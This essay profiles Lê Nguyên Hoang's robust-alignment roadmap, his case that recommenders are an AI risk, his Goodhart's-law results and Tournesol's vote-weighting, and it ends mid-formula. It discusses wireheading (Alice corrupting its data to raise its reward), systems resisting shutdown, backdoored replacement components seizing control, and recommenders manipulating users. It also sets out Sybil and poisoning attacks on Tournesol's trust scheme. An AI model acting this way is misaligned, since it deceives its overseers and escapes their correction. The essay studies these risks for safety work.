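# Lê Nguyên Hoang on robust alignment, recommender algorithms and Tournesol

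## From mathematics to a plan for robust alignment, 2012 to 2020

Lê Nguyên Hoang is a mathematician and science communicator who works on AI safety. French-speaking audiences know him for Science4All, a YouTube channel about mathematics and science. He is also president and a co-founder of Tournesol, a platform where volunteers compare videos to decide which deserve a wider audience. He argues that the algorithms that choose what people watch and read are already a major AI risk, and that an AI system is safe only if it withstands bad data, hostile users and a badly chosen objective.

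Hoang took an engineering degree at the École polytechnique in France and a doctorate in applied mathematics at Polytechnique Montréal, then did postdoctoral research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2016 he joined EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, as a science communicator, according to AMLD, a machine learning conference at EPFL. He had launched Science4All in April 2012 as a website where researchers would explain their work to the public. He recalls in *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, the site's autobiographical page, that many friends promised articles but few delivered, so he wrote a great many himself. He later moved into video. The French channel had over 165,000 subscribers in early 2020 and over 170,000 by that June. A later profile, Polytechnique Insights' *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, puts the number above 220,000.

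In his first book, *La formule du savoir* (published in English as *Equation of Knowledge* in 2020), Hoang argues that Bayes' rule can serve as a single method for all of science. The rule is a formula for revising the probability of a theory when new data arrive. It needs a starting probability for every theory, which Hoang calls a prejudice. He also wrote *Turing à la plage*, a popular book on AI, with the EPFL computer scientist Rachid Guerraoui, and co-hosted Robustly Beneficial, a podcast and reading group that discussed a new paper on AI ethics each week, including one on the contest between pro- and anti-vaccination views online.

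### What could go wrong, and how soon

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people want from it. Much of Hoang's work concerns the alignment of recommender algorithms, which choose the videos, posts or products shown to each user. These algorithms learn from their users' behaviour, and anyone can become a user, so they are exposed to data poisoning, in which somebody feeds a learning system false or malicious data to change its behaviour. One method, which security researchers call a Sybil attack, is for a single actor to run thousands of fake accounts that pose as separate people and watch, like and complain in bulk. Robust alignment is Hoang's term for alignment that survives such attacks, as well as bugs, side effects and doubt about what is morally right.

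His plan for robust alignment first appeared in 2018 as *A Roadmap for the Value-Loading Problem*. "Value loading" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for encoding moral values in a machine. A revision from February 2020 is titled *A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment*.

The 2018 paper begins by arguing that alignment work is urgent. A 2016 survey of AI researchers had put a 10% probability on human-level AI by 2025, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Hoang did not think the survey very reliable. Its median respondent had expected machines to need another 12 years to master the board game Go, but the program AlphaGo did so within months. He took this unreliability as a reason for more worry, since greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely. His argument concerned near-worst cases and precautions that take years to build. He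 gave his own probability as "at least 1%" in one place and "at least 10%" in another. No machine met the survey's definition by the end of 2025, but that is only weak evidence against a probability of 1%, or even 10%.

Because companies and countries are racing, Hoang also expects them to discard any safety measure that is expensive or slows them down. He distrusts human supervision too, since a recommender handles far too much data for people to check or take over its work, and the person holding the off switch may be tired, drunk or under blackmail. He therefore tried to make systems safe through the rewards they receive.

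### Five components and a vaccine rumour

The roadmap assumes reinforcement learning, in which a system observes the state of the world, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its internal parameters to earn more reward later. For a video recommender, the action is the next suggestion, and the reward is commonly some measure of the viewer's attention. Hoang focuses mostly on where the reward should come from rather than on the learning procedure. He divides the work among five components with human names. Erin (Steve in the 2018 text) collects data, Dave infers the state of the world from the data, Charlie scores how desirable that state is, Bob turns the scores into rewards, and Alice acts to maximize the rewards. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do good most effectively, Hoang, posting as len.hoang.lnh, conceded that personifying AI has bad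 side effects but still found it a useful way to anticipate what a reinforcement learner will do.

Suppose that false claims about a vaccine are spreading on a large video site, and that Alice is the site's recommender. Erin would get watch times and clicks from the site's own logs, but almost no information about whether anyone skipped a vaccination as a result. The open internet can provide some of the missing information, but it is full of fake news, fraudulent entries and hacked posts. Hoang therefore wants investment in better measurement. He cites work that estimates poverty and farm output from satellite images; in the vaccine example, the equivalent would be estimating vaccination rates and hospital admissions. Cryptography and blockchain-style ledgers can make records traceable and hard to alter, though they cannot ensure that a record is true when somebody enters it. Collecting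 more data also threatens privacy. Hoang lists partial remedies such as differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to hide any one person's contribution.

Dave has to work out what is going on from data that somebody may have poisoned. This is where Bayes' rule comes in:

$$P(T \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(D)}$$

Here *T* is a theory about the world and *D* the data, and the rule gives the probability of the theory given the data. One theory can be that the data are fake. Suppose thousands of comments suddenly report injuries from the vaccine. Beforehand, Dave assigned 2% to the theory that the vaccine is injuring many people, 20% to the theory that some group is running fake accounts, and 78% to neither. Such a flood of comments has a probability of 90% under each of the first two theories and 1% under the third. With these made-up numbers, the rule gives about 9% for real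 injuries, 87% for fake accounts and 4% for neither. Real injuries are now more than four times as likely as before, so Dave should not dismiss them, but hospital records would be far more useful than another thousand comments. The answer depends heavily on the starting 2% and 20%, which somebody has to choose. The exact calculation is also impractical with a realistic number of theories, so Hoang would have Dave sample a manageable set of plausible worlds and pass them on with their probabilities.

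### Preferences, volitions and the median

Charlie must determine which of these worlds is better, and for whom. Researchers can try to infer people's values from their behaviour by working back to the rewards that would explain it, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. Hoang considers it a promising first step. But behaviour reveals people's preferences, which they do not always endorse. Someone may click on every alarming vaccine video and still wish for a feed without them. That wish is an example of volition, which is what a person would prefer to prefer after reflection.

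In the roadmap, volition belongs to an imaginary "me++", a version of you who is smarter, has thought about morality for much longer and has analysed all imaginable data. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who called it coherent extrapolated volition. Hoang supports it with history. Moral intuitions about slavery, homosexuality and the treatment of women changed completely within a century or less, so he argues that today's intuitions will probably change too. That seems right, but the history doesn't show which way they will change, and people can't check a forecast of what they would think after reflection they will never do. Hoang treats working out this volition as mostly a prediction problem, to be answered with a range of likely values. He expects the answers to shock people, and he considers how to bring people round to the views of their better selves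 another open research problem. A video site that hid popular videos because of such a forecast would face that problem almost immediately.

Even well-informed volitions will conflict. Social choice theory, the mathematics of combining many people's preferences into one, includes proofs that no method has every desirable property, so Hoang settles for a workable one. His candidate is majority judgment, a voting method from Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki. Everyone scores each state of the world, and the group's score is usually the median, the middle value. Suppose five people score a feed full of anti-vaccine videos at −8, −6, −5, 2 and 9. The average is −1.6 and the median is −5. If the last person writes 1,000 instead of 9, the average jumps to about 197 but the median stays at −5, so that person gains nothing by exaggerating. However, someone who creates enough fake accounts to control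 more than half of the votes controls the median.

Hoang also considers a stricter rule to protect minorities. Instead of the middle value, the group could take the value one tenth of the way up from the bottom, so that a state scores badly as soon as more than 10% of people score it badly. This would stop a majority from overriding a minority, but it would also let 11% of the voters, real or fake, force a low score on anything they disliked, including a feed of accurate vaccine advice. Because stronger protection for minorities weakens protection against attackers, Hoang leaves the choice of threshold open. He also leaves open how to compare one person's 5 with another's, since the standard theory of utility does not fix a common scale between people.

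### Rewards that nobody can hack

Bob could give Charlie's average score directly to Alice. Hoang thinks this is probably a bad idea because of wireheading, in which a system raises its reward by corrupting the process that computes it. If Alice gets more reward when viewers seem well informed about vaccines, it can either inform them or arrange for Erin to receive fake survey answers. In the second case, Dave infers that the public is well informed, Charlie approves, and the reward rises while the rumour keeps spreading.

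As a remedy, Hoang proposes making part of Alice's reward depend on the health of the other components. Alice would earn more when Erin's data are reliable and when Dave and Charlie report little uncertainty, and Bob would have to weigh this against the resources used for checking. An obvious flaw is that penalizing reported uncertainty also rewards Alice for making Dave falsely confident. Hoang suggests having an adversarial AI continually test Dave, which helps as long as Alice cannot fool the tester too.

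Hoang calls Alice "the real danger", because only Alice acts on the outside world without constraint. A reinforcement learner improves by trying things out, and a recommender that tried out anti-vaccine videos on a million undecided parents would put those parents at risk in order to learn. Alice should therefore simulate the likely consequences before acting. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct or stop it. Hoang doubts that an off switch can ensure this, since a system that loses reward when interrupted has an incentive to avoid interruption. He does not rule out letting Bob switch Alice off, but thinks Bob might do better to steer Alice by changing the rewards.

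All of this fails if an attacker captures the only Bob, so the roadmap calls for many copies of every component, with a rule such as the median to combine their outputs. With eleven Bobs, an attacker who takes over five still cannot push the median outside the range that the six honest ones report. Hoang borrows this approach from engineers of distributed systems, who use the word Byzantine for participants that may behave in any way, including maliciously. The approach is limited because eleven copies of the same program share the same flaws, so one exploit may capture them all.

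The copies of Bob will also need replacing over time, and Alice is the most likely to build better ones. Hoang imagines new Bobs that behave well until they are numerous enough to take over, and then award Alice infinite rewards. This is the fake-account problem within the AI system itself. Cryptographic signatures can prevent Alice from impersonating an existing Bob, but they cannot reveal a back door in a new one. Hoang calls vetting new Bobs an uncharted area of research.

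Hoang writes that much of the plan is speculative and that the roadmap is "full of gaps and false good ideas". The largest gap concerns Bob. Hoang wants Alice to have an ongoing incentive to improve Erin, Dave and Charlie, ideally until they have more computing power than Alice does, but he admits that he sees no straightforward way to create one. The paper divides an intimidating problem into parts that different specialists could work on separately, but it reports no experiments and proves no theorems.

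### *Le fabuleux chantier*

To recruit those specialists, Hoang wrote *Le fabuleux chantier* (2019, roughly "the fabulous construction site") for the general public with El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a computer scientist then at EPFL. Shortly before publication, they set out the book's argument for English readers in *Our forthcoming AI Safety book*. They argue that making AI beneficial is urgent and a huge challenge, so people with all sorts of talents should get the best possible conditions to work on it. They want psychologists, economists, jurists, legislators and investors as well as mathematicians.

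El Mhamdi and Hoang base their case for urgency first on recommender algorithms and their side effects. They repeat the 1% estimate for human-level AI by 2025 but say that sceptics can reject it and still accept the rest, which makes the book's argument stronger than the 2018 paper's. They also argue against trying to slow AI down much, partly because they think financial and political incentives make it unrealistic and partly because of the good that AI could do in areas such as healthcare and energy. Their chapter on control repeats the doubts about off switches, using YouTube's recommender as an example. They say that stopping it would probably require persuading a large part of the company's board, and that hackers could exploit any switch that made stopping it easier.

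The book's working title was "AI kills". One reader of the outline objected that a sensationalist title on a book for the general public could shape the discussion in unintended ways. El Mhamdi and Hoang first defended it as deliberate clickbait, then gave in and changed it. The same reader doubted that more talk of AI ethics in companies would help, because the field mostly needed academic talent for research. They replied that big technology companies could share their dilemmas and perhaps some of their code, and that approaching academics one at a time might not reach enough of them. But the reader had a point, because researchers are needed for the challenge that El Mhamdi and Hoang rank as perhaps the most critical and most neglected, which is designing rewards that a system has no incentive to hack.

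Hoang and El Mhamdi hoped the example of YouTube would get readers past the Terminator cliché, and Hoang also built his talk *The fabulous endeavor* (2020) on it. The example did not always work. When the programme *How to make artificial intelligence work for you* (2020) presented the book that April, its summary described AI as already part of everyday life but identified Hoang and El Mhamdi's major concern as superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

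Hoang saw the two concerns as closely linked. He wrote on the forum, as len.hoang.lnh, that aligning recommenders might even be harder than aligning artificial general intelligence, because people must get the objective right without a general intelligence to help them. He called recommenders a "perfect practice playground" for research, advocacy and policing. The comparison leaves out that a company can retrain a bad recommender next month, whereas people fear they would get no second chance with a far more capable system.

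## The case that recommender algorithms are already a major AI risk, 2019 to 2025

A company can retrain a bad recommender only if it notices the harm and wants to stop it. Hoang doubts that companies reliably do either. In posts and comments on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, he argued that recommenders are a major AI risk already. He did not set the argument out formally, but it rests on four premises:

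- Recommenders are among the most powerful maximizing algorithms in existence.
- A maximizer can be dangerous however harmless its purpose sounds.
- Recommenders choose much of what billions of people watch and read.
- Worse public debate makes every other risk harder to handle.

Hoang wrote in 2020 that companies had invested far more money and computing power in recommender algorithms than in GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model. He also stressed how little anyone understands these algorithms. Users were uploading 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, so nobody could see more than a small fraction of the data behind its recommendations.

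The premise about purpose comes from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any capability could have almost any goal. The usual example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Hoang concluded that people who fear such a machine should not dismiss recommenders just because suggesting videos is a humble task. That is fair, but the thesis does not show that recommenders are capable, and some maximizers, such as chess programs, are harmless.

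Their reach is easier to document. YouTube's *You know what's cool?* (2017) announced that people were watching a billion hours of its videos every day. In January 2018 its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said at the CES trade show that recommendations drove 70% of that viewing time, according to Quartz's *YouTube's recommendations drive 70% of what we watch*, or more than 75%, according to CBS News' *CES* (2018). Hoang uses 70% and usually applies it to views, although both reports concern viewing time. Neither figure measures how different people's viewing would be without the recommender, since they would still find videos in other ways. The audience has kept growing. Alphabet, YouTube's owner, counted 2 billion viewers a day in May 2026, and YouTube (2026) reported 200 billion daily views for its short videos alone.

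Hoang treats the damage to public debate as what the philosopher Toby Ord calls a risk factor, something that makes catastrophes more likely without being one itself. His example is a public absorbed in political scandals during a pandemic much worse than COVID-19. *Science Communication Desperately Needs More Aligned Recommendation Algorithms* (Hoang, 2020) describes a real case from 14 March 2020, when 39 French science YouTubers, including Hoang, released a joint video urging viewers to keep their distance and stay home. It drew half a million views. Hoang estimated that it saved about 10 lives and might have saved hundreds if YouTube's algorithm had brought it 10 million views. He assumed that the video won over half of the viewers who were not already careful, and he warned that the result was very sensitive to such assumptions. The estimate is too uncertain to rely on heavily, but the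 case explains why he worries more about "mute news" than about fake news. Mute news is important information that hardly anyone sees because other things fill the feed, and removing false videos does not make it more visible.

### Effective altruism and the choice of cause

The Effective Altruism Forum serves the effective altruism movement, whose members often rank causes by scale (how big a problem is), neglectedness (how few people work on it) and tractability (how much further work would help). Many prioritize existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

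In *Short-term AI alignment as a priority cause*, Hoang (2020) proposed that aligning today's algorithms should come before every other cause. He connected it to causes the movement already supported. Measles killed 140,000 people in 2018, and he supposed that better information might have prevented a tenth of those deaths, or 14,000. An aligned recommender could also point donors to effective charities and make more people aware of factory farming. He wrote that he cared so much about short-term alignment because he saw it as the most effective route to aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, so he was not asking readers to give up on existential risk. He expected present-day examples to persuade scientists, managers and politicians who had no patience for speculation about the far future.

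Several readers were unconvinced. Two pointed out that Hoang had shown the cause to be worthwhile but had not compared it with any other, as he would need to do to call it the *greatest* priority. Another asked whose values the aligned recommender would serve. The average meat-eater probably does not want videos about animal suffering, and a libertarian or a socialist could equally say that an aligned algorithm would promote their ideology. Hoang could appeal to volition and say that meat-eaters would want those videos after reflection, but the post offers no evidence for that.

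Vendrov and Nixon had made a case similar to Hoang's in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* and tried to quantify it. Commenting as len.hoang.lnh, Hoang thought that they had underestimated the problem's scale and neglectedness but overestimated its tractability, because creators adapt their videos to exploit every change in a recommender. He considered a near-perfect recommender out of reach and put his hope in many small improvements.

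Hoang's relations with effective altruists were sometimes tense. In February 2021, after two AI ethics researchers had left Google in disputed circumstances, he complained in *Google's ethics is alarming* (2021) that effective altruists were neglecting the ethics of the company's algorithms. Commenters found his accompanying video sensationalist and objected that he had left out Google's account of the departures.

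Other forum users accepted that social media did terrible things but could not see how it could cause an existential catastrophe. On LessWrong, Hoang suggested one way it could happen. Addictive videos anger and radicalize some viewers, which raises international tensions and therefore the risk of nuclear war. He conceded that the increase in risk might not be dramatic but thought it was already happening. Each step is plausible, but he did not estimate how strong any of these effects was.

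### When does maximizing the wrong thing do harm?

YouTube's 2017 announcement also explained that the company had switched from counting views to counting watch time, because it wanted people to enjoy videos and thought watch time was a better sign that they did. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the warning that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. El Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out conditions under which the law holds. They had cited the work as a manuscript in 2020.

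Their model has one equation:

$$M = G + \xi$$

*G* is how good an option really is for the goal, *M* is its score on the measure, and *ξ* is the discrepancy between them. An option could be a video, a research paper or an entire algorithm. Someone ranks the options by *M* and keeps only the top fraction *α*, which means those that score at least some threshold $m_\alpha$. The model then tracks the correlation between goal and measure among the options that remain:

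$$\rho_\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(G, M \mid M \ge m_\alpha)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(G \mid M \ge m_\alpha)\;\mathrm{Var}(M \mid M \ge m_\alpha)}}$$

Under the weak Goodhart's law, this correlation falls to zero as the selection gets stricter, so pushing the measure further is useless for the goal. The strong law describes the case where the correlation turns negative and pushing further is harmful. Most of the theorems assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal.

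When the goal and the discrepancy both follow bell curves, the correlation fades very slowly. If it is 0.9 across all options, it is still about 0.54 among the top 1% and about 0.36 among the top one in a million. The average goal keeps rising as the selection gets stricter, so there is little to fear in this case.

A power law gives a different result because extreme values are far more common. Suppose that *G* runs from 0 to 1 and that an option needs a measure of at least 10 to be selected. A worthless option, with *G* = 0, needs a discrepancy of at least 10, while an excellent one, with *G* = 1, needs at least 9. Under one such power law, the discrepancies above any high threshold average 1.5 times that threshold. The selected worthless options therefore have an average measure of 15, and the selected excellent ones average 13.5 + 1 = 14.5. Among the selected options, a higher measure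 is then a sign of a worse option. With a bell curve, it is a sign of a better one, because discrepancies above a higher threshold exceed it by less on average.

Excellent options are still somewhat more likely to get through, since a discrepancy of 9 is more common than one of 10. But if the bar rises to 1,000, they need a discrepancy of 999 instead of 1,000, which is hardly an advantage. As selection gets stricter, the average goal among the selected options first rises, then falls back towards the average of all options. It cannot fall below that average as long as the discrepancy is independent of the goal, because a better option always has at least as good a chance of clearing the bar. Under this form of the strong law, stricter selection can therefore undo all the gains from selection, but it cannot make the outcome worse than a random choice.

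El Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rule of thumb for when to stop selecting, based on the correlation *ρ* across all options:

$$\alpha \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho^2} - 1}$$

With a correlation of 0.9, it is unsafe to select more narrowly than the top 48% or so. With 0.99 the limit is about 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. A recommender picks a few videos out of billions, which is far more selective than any of these limits. But the rule holds only up to a constant factor, and only for a goal with an upper limit. When the goal is heavy-tailed too, the harm begins only at much stricter selection. In one such example the rule would put the limit at one option in 256, yet the harm begins at around one in four million. If the goal has the heavier tail of the two, the correlation among the top options approaches 1, and the measure works better as selection becomes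 stricter. The result therefore depends on the tails, which the paper does not measure for any real recommender.

### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

Independence is a doubtful assumption for videos, because watch time may overstate the value of a misleading or addictive video much more than that of a good one. El Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the discrepancy has a heavier tail for worse options, as it may for videos, maximizing the measure can make the expected goal fall without limit. This can happen even if the discrepancy averages zero and has the same small variance for every value of the goal, so an ordinary test of average error would not detect the problem.

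El Mhamdi extended this work without Hoang in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El Mhamdi, 2025), which drops the independence assumption in two settings. In one, the goal and the discrepancy follow bell curves and may depend on each other. The correlation among the top options still goes to zero, but the goal keeps growing as long as it varies more than the discrepancy. Majka and El Mhamdi call this the benign Goodhart's law.

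In their other setting, the goal cannot fall below zero, and the discrepancy is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is small. As the threshold *m* rises, the expected goal among options that score above it falls to zero, the worst possible value. It shrinks in proportion to $1/m^{\,b-1}$, where *b* is the exponent of the discrepancy's power law. Raising *m* tenfold divides the expected goal by 100 when *b* is 3, and by 10,000 when *b* is 5. Surprisingly, the expected goal shrinks faster when the tail is lighter (larger *b*). Heavier tails are therefore not always worse, and a safety test has to examine how the error relates to the goal as well as how large the error can get.

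Majka and El Mhamdi also change the definitions, calling the law strong only when the expected goal goes to its minimum. By that standard, the independent power-law case above is weak, because the goal only falls back to the average.

### A simulated addicted user

Recommenders have a further problem, because they change the people they serve. Engineers usually test an algorithm on records of past behaviour, but those records come from users whom the new algorithm has not yet influenced. El Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the danger with a simulation in which every recommendation is a number. The user has a built-in taste *θ* of 0.2, and their current taste is a weighted average of that number and everything recommended so far:

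$$\theta_t = \frac{a\,\theta + x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_t}{a + t}$$

A small *a* means that the user's taste drifts quickly towards what the algorithm shows them. After each recommendation, the user asks for a higher or lower number, and the algorithm moves that way by a step that shrinks over time. The algorithms differ only in the size of the step. Each one earns points over 100 rounds for staying close to the user's current taste. In the measure, *a* is 50, but for the real user it is 5, so the designers have underestimated how addictive the recommendations are.

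El Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 step sizes at random. The goal and the measure had a correlation of 0.8, which many engineers would find reassuring. The algorithm that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal. The highest available goal score was 56,539, so choosing by the measure lost more than 98% of the achievable score.

Part of that gap comes from the scoring formula. A single recommendation that exactly matched the user's taste would earn 100,000 points, more than either winner's total over 100 rounds, so a few near-exact matches can decide the ranking. The goal also rewards matching the user's *current* taste, however much the algorithm has shifted it. The simulation therefore shows the loss from misjudging addiction but leaves out the harm of addiction itself. El Mhamdi and Hoang say the simulation only suggests that nobody can rule out the danger,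 especially where there are feedback loops, and is not compelling evidence about what happens in practice.

According to a footnote, El Mhamdi did part of the work while he was at Google, and the paper stalled there because it named YouTube among platforms that optimize for engagement. Some of the main reviewers for "sensitive topics" would have accepted the same passage if it had named only other platforms.

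### Would YouTube's algorithm become generally intelligent?

Hoang once saw a high probability of YouTube's algorithm reaching the level of AGI within about ten years, according to Adam Shimi's *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk* (2021). Shimi was less confident but thought the idea worth discussing. YouTube had a financial reason to keep improving the algorithm, a huge record of human behaviour to train it on, and Google's money and researchers.

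Shimi also explained how such an algorithm could do damage just by suggesting videos. A system rewarded for good predictions can get more reward by making people more predictable. If it shows a political video that makes viewers more extreme, they come back for more extreme videos, as the system predicted. One commenter replied that this depends on the training, since a model scored on how well it predicts past data doesn't score higher by changing what viewers do in future. Shimi agreed, but expected YouTube to move towards reinforcement learning, where the reward depends on what viewers do next.

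Another commenter argued that YouTube would lose money if it ran a dangerously capable model for every recommendation. GPT-3 already cost about 6 cents per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and a dangerously capable system would probably have to be several orders of magnitude larger, while a creator earned perhaps 1 to 3 cents per advertisement viewed. The commenter became less sure while doing the calculation, because a better model might also bring in much more revenue. The commenter also argued that YouTube was not trying to build AGI, and that a rich company that *was* trying would get there first.

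Hoang returned to the subject that September in *Pathways* (2021), after Google announced a "general purpose intelligence system". He asked readers who doubted that a recommender could be an AGI whether they rejected the orthogonality thesis. One replied that training on video titles and viewing statistics does not reward planning in the physical world until a system is already intelligent, and that YouTube's engineers would stop adding resources once the recommendations stopped improving.

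The sceptics had the stronger argument here. General capability has since come through language models, built by companies that were aiming for it, including Google. Hoang was right that Google would pursue general AI at great scale, but its recommender was not the route. This defeats the most dramatic version of his argument but not his claim about public debate, which does not depend on AGI.

### Experiments on real feeds

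That claim requires that changing a feed changes what people think or feel. As evidence, Hoang cited a Facebook experiment that hid some emotional posts from users for a week. Users who saw fewer negative posts wrote more positive ones, and users who saw fewer positive posts wrote more negative ones. Hoang stressed how small the intervention was, but the effect was tiny too. In the published results (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014), hiding positive posts lowered the share of positive words in people's own posts by about 0.1 percentage points.

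Much larger tests followed during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranking. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform for three months. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarization and knowledge did not change significantly. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues (2023) cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for some 23,000 users and found no measurable effect on their attitudes.

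These results are evidence against the idea that a few months of engagement ranking change an individual's politics much. They are weaker evidence about society as a whole, because everyone else kept the ordinary feed, and politicians and journalists kept writing for it. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu, Savas and colleagues, 2025) reports similar findings from a video site built to resemble YouTube, Hoang's main example. The researchers changed the balance of recommendations for nearly 9,000 people and detected little effect on their opinions.

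An experiment on X (formerly Twitter) suggests one reason why the Meta studies may have missed effects of ranking. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues (2026) assigned about 5,000 American users to a ranked or a time-ordered feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed moved towards more conservative opinions on several issues, but those who switched away from it did not move back. Neither switch significantly changed how much people disliked the other party. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking was off. Switching an algorithm off, as Guess and colleagues did, may therefore reveal little about the effects of first switching it on.

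Dislike of the other party did change when researchers targeted it. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them down the feed for some participants and up for others. After ten days, participants whose feeds ranked these posts lower felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those whose feeds ranked them higher felt about 2 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years of change in such feelings in the United States. The effect was small and the experiment short, and nobody knows how long the change would last or how it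 would add up across a country. But the researchers produced it without X's cooperation and without removing any posts, which supports Hoang's hope that small changes to a recommender can do some good.

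## Tournesol and its algorithms, 2021 to 2026

Tournesol (French for "sunflower") relies on volunteers to judge which videos should be recommended, whereas Piccardi and colleagues let a language model decide which posts to move down the feed. A contributor picks two YouTube videos and moves a slider between −10 and 10 to show which one should be recommended more widely, and by how much. Zero means both should be recommended equally. Software then combines everyone's comparisons into a public score for each video.

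In the project's white paper, *Tournesol* (2021), Hoang, Faucon and colleagues claim that data poisoning makes any algorithm trained on uncontrolled data untrustworthy. They propose a large, secure, public database of human judgments about what algorithms should promote or stop promoting. Other developers could use it to train recommenders and perhaps language models. They conclude that no learning algorithm can be safe until such a database exists. That goes too far, since a program that learns chess by playing against itself needs no human judgments. The claim is more convincing for recommenders, but even a perfectly secure database only records what its contributors wanted.

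Hoang and colleagues preferred comparisons to star ratings because people use stars very differently. If mathematics videos attract very strict viewers, a careful mathematics video may get a lower reliability rating than a sloppy video on another subject. But comparisons take more effort than a one-click "like" because a contributor has to know both videos and weigh them against each other.

That effort may bring the answers closer to volition, since the question is what other people should see. People can still answer hastily, so the platform also recorded response times and slider movements, which might help researchers recognize considered answers. The white paper leaves how to do this as an open problem.

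Contributors can also compare videos on nine optional criteria, including reliability, clarity and whether a video encourages better habits. By May 2021, the answers on reliability and clarity were so closely correlated that Hoang and colleagues called the criteria somewhat redundant. The answers might also have been correlated because people gave the videos they liked high marks for everything.

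A few contributors had provided most of the ratings by then, and they mostly chose videos they thought worth recommending. The database therefore contained little information about what algorithms should stop promoting. Hoang and colleagues also expected young, male, technology-savvy people to be overrepresented, and were considering extra voting rights for underrepresented groups. But contributors report their own demographic details, so an attacker could claim to belong to whichever group's votes counted most.

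### Trust and voting rights

Since September 2023 Tournesol has computed its scores with Solidago, an open-source program. A team including Hoang describes it in Beylerian, Colbois and colleagues (2022), *Tournesol: Permissionless Collaborative Algorithmic Governance with Security Guarantees*, which they revised in 2024. Solidago works in six steps:

1. **Trust:** estimate how far each account can be trusted to belong to a real person who has no other account.
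2. **Voting rights:** decide how much each account counts for each video.
3. **Individual scores:** turn each user's comparisons into that user's own scores.
4. **Scaling:** put all users' scores on one scale.
5. **Aggregation:** combine them into one score per video.
6. **Display:** convert the result into numbers that people can easily read.

Tournesol starts by giving trust to accounts whose owners have confirmed an email address from a domain where fake accounts would be hard to mass-produce, such as those of EPFL or the World Health Organization. Gmail addresses do not qualify. Hoang and colleagues admitted that this rule excludes most potential contributors and still cannot guarantee that every verified account is genuine. The rule also favours people who belong to certain institutions.

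To let others in, users can vouch for accounts that they believe to be genuine, and trust then spreads from account to account. Without a limit, one careless or dishonest user could create as much trust as they liked. Solidago therefore reduces trust at every step by a factor *β*, which is 0.8. An account can pass on at most 80% of its trust, the recipients can pass on 80% of that, and so on:

$$\beta + \beta^2 + \beta^3 + \dots = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta} = 4$$

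One user's vouches can shift the total trust in the system by at most four times that user's own trust, no matter how many fake accounts they vouch for.

Untrusted accounts still get some voting rights, because many belong to honest people with a Gmail address. For each video, Solidago allows voting rights to exceed trust by a total of 2, plus a tenth of the combined trust of everyone who rated the video. If ten fully trusted users and 100 untrusted accounts rate the same video publicly (private ratings carry less weight), the allowed excess is 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3. Each untrusted account gets 0.03 of a vote, so together they have 3 votes, against 10 for the trusted users. If an attacker increased the number of untrusted accounts to a million, they would still share 3 votes.

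This stops the easiest attack, but a corrupted trusted user is much more dangerous. Suppose one of the ten vouches for the 100 fake accounts and, in the worst case, gives them a combined trust of 4. The tolerated excess rises to 2 + 0.1 × 14 = 3.4, so the fake accounts hold 7.4 votes. With the corrupted user's own vote, the attacker has 8.4 votes against 9 for the honest users. Two corrupted users could easily outvote the honest ones. The defence also depends on trusted people having rated the video. On an obscure video, untrusted accounts may hold all the votes, and then only the aggregation step limits the damage.

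### From comparisons to scores

Suppose a contributor puts video A slightly above B and B far above C. To turn such reports into scores, Solidago uses a method that Hoang developed with Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*. The classical Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, is closely related to the Elo ratings of chess players. It gives every item a hidden score *θ* and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often one item beats the other:

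$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{e^{\theta_a} + e^{\theta_b}}$$

A video one point ahead of another would win about 73% of their comparisons. The classical model handles only wins and losses, but Tournesol's first algorithm put slider positions into it anyway. As a result, a slider left exactly in the middle had no effect, as if the contributor had skipped the question, even though a tie is useful evidence that the two scores should be close.

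The generalized model handles degrees of preference. If *r* is the report divided by 10, and positive when *a* is the better video, its probability is

$$p(r \mid \theta_a - \theta_b) \propto f(r)\, e^{r(\theta_a - \theta_b)}$$

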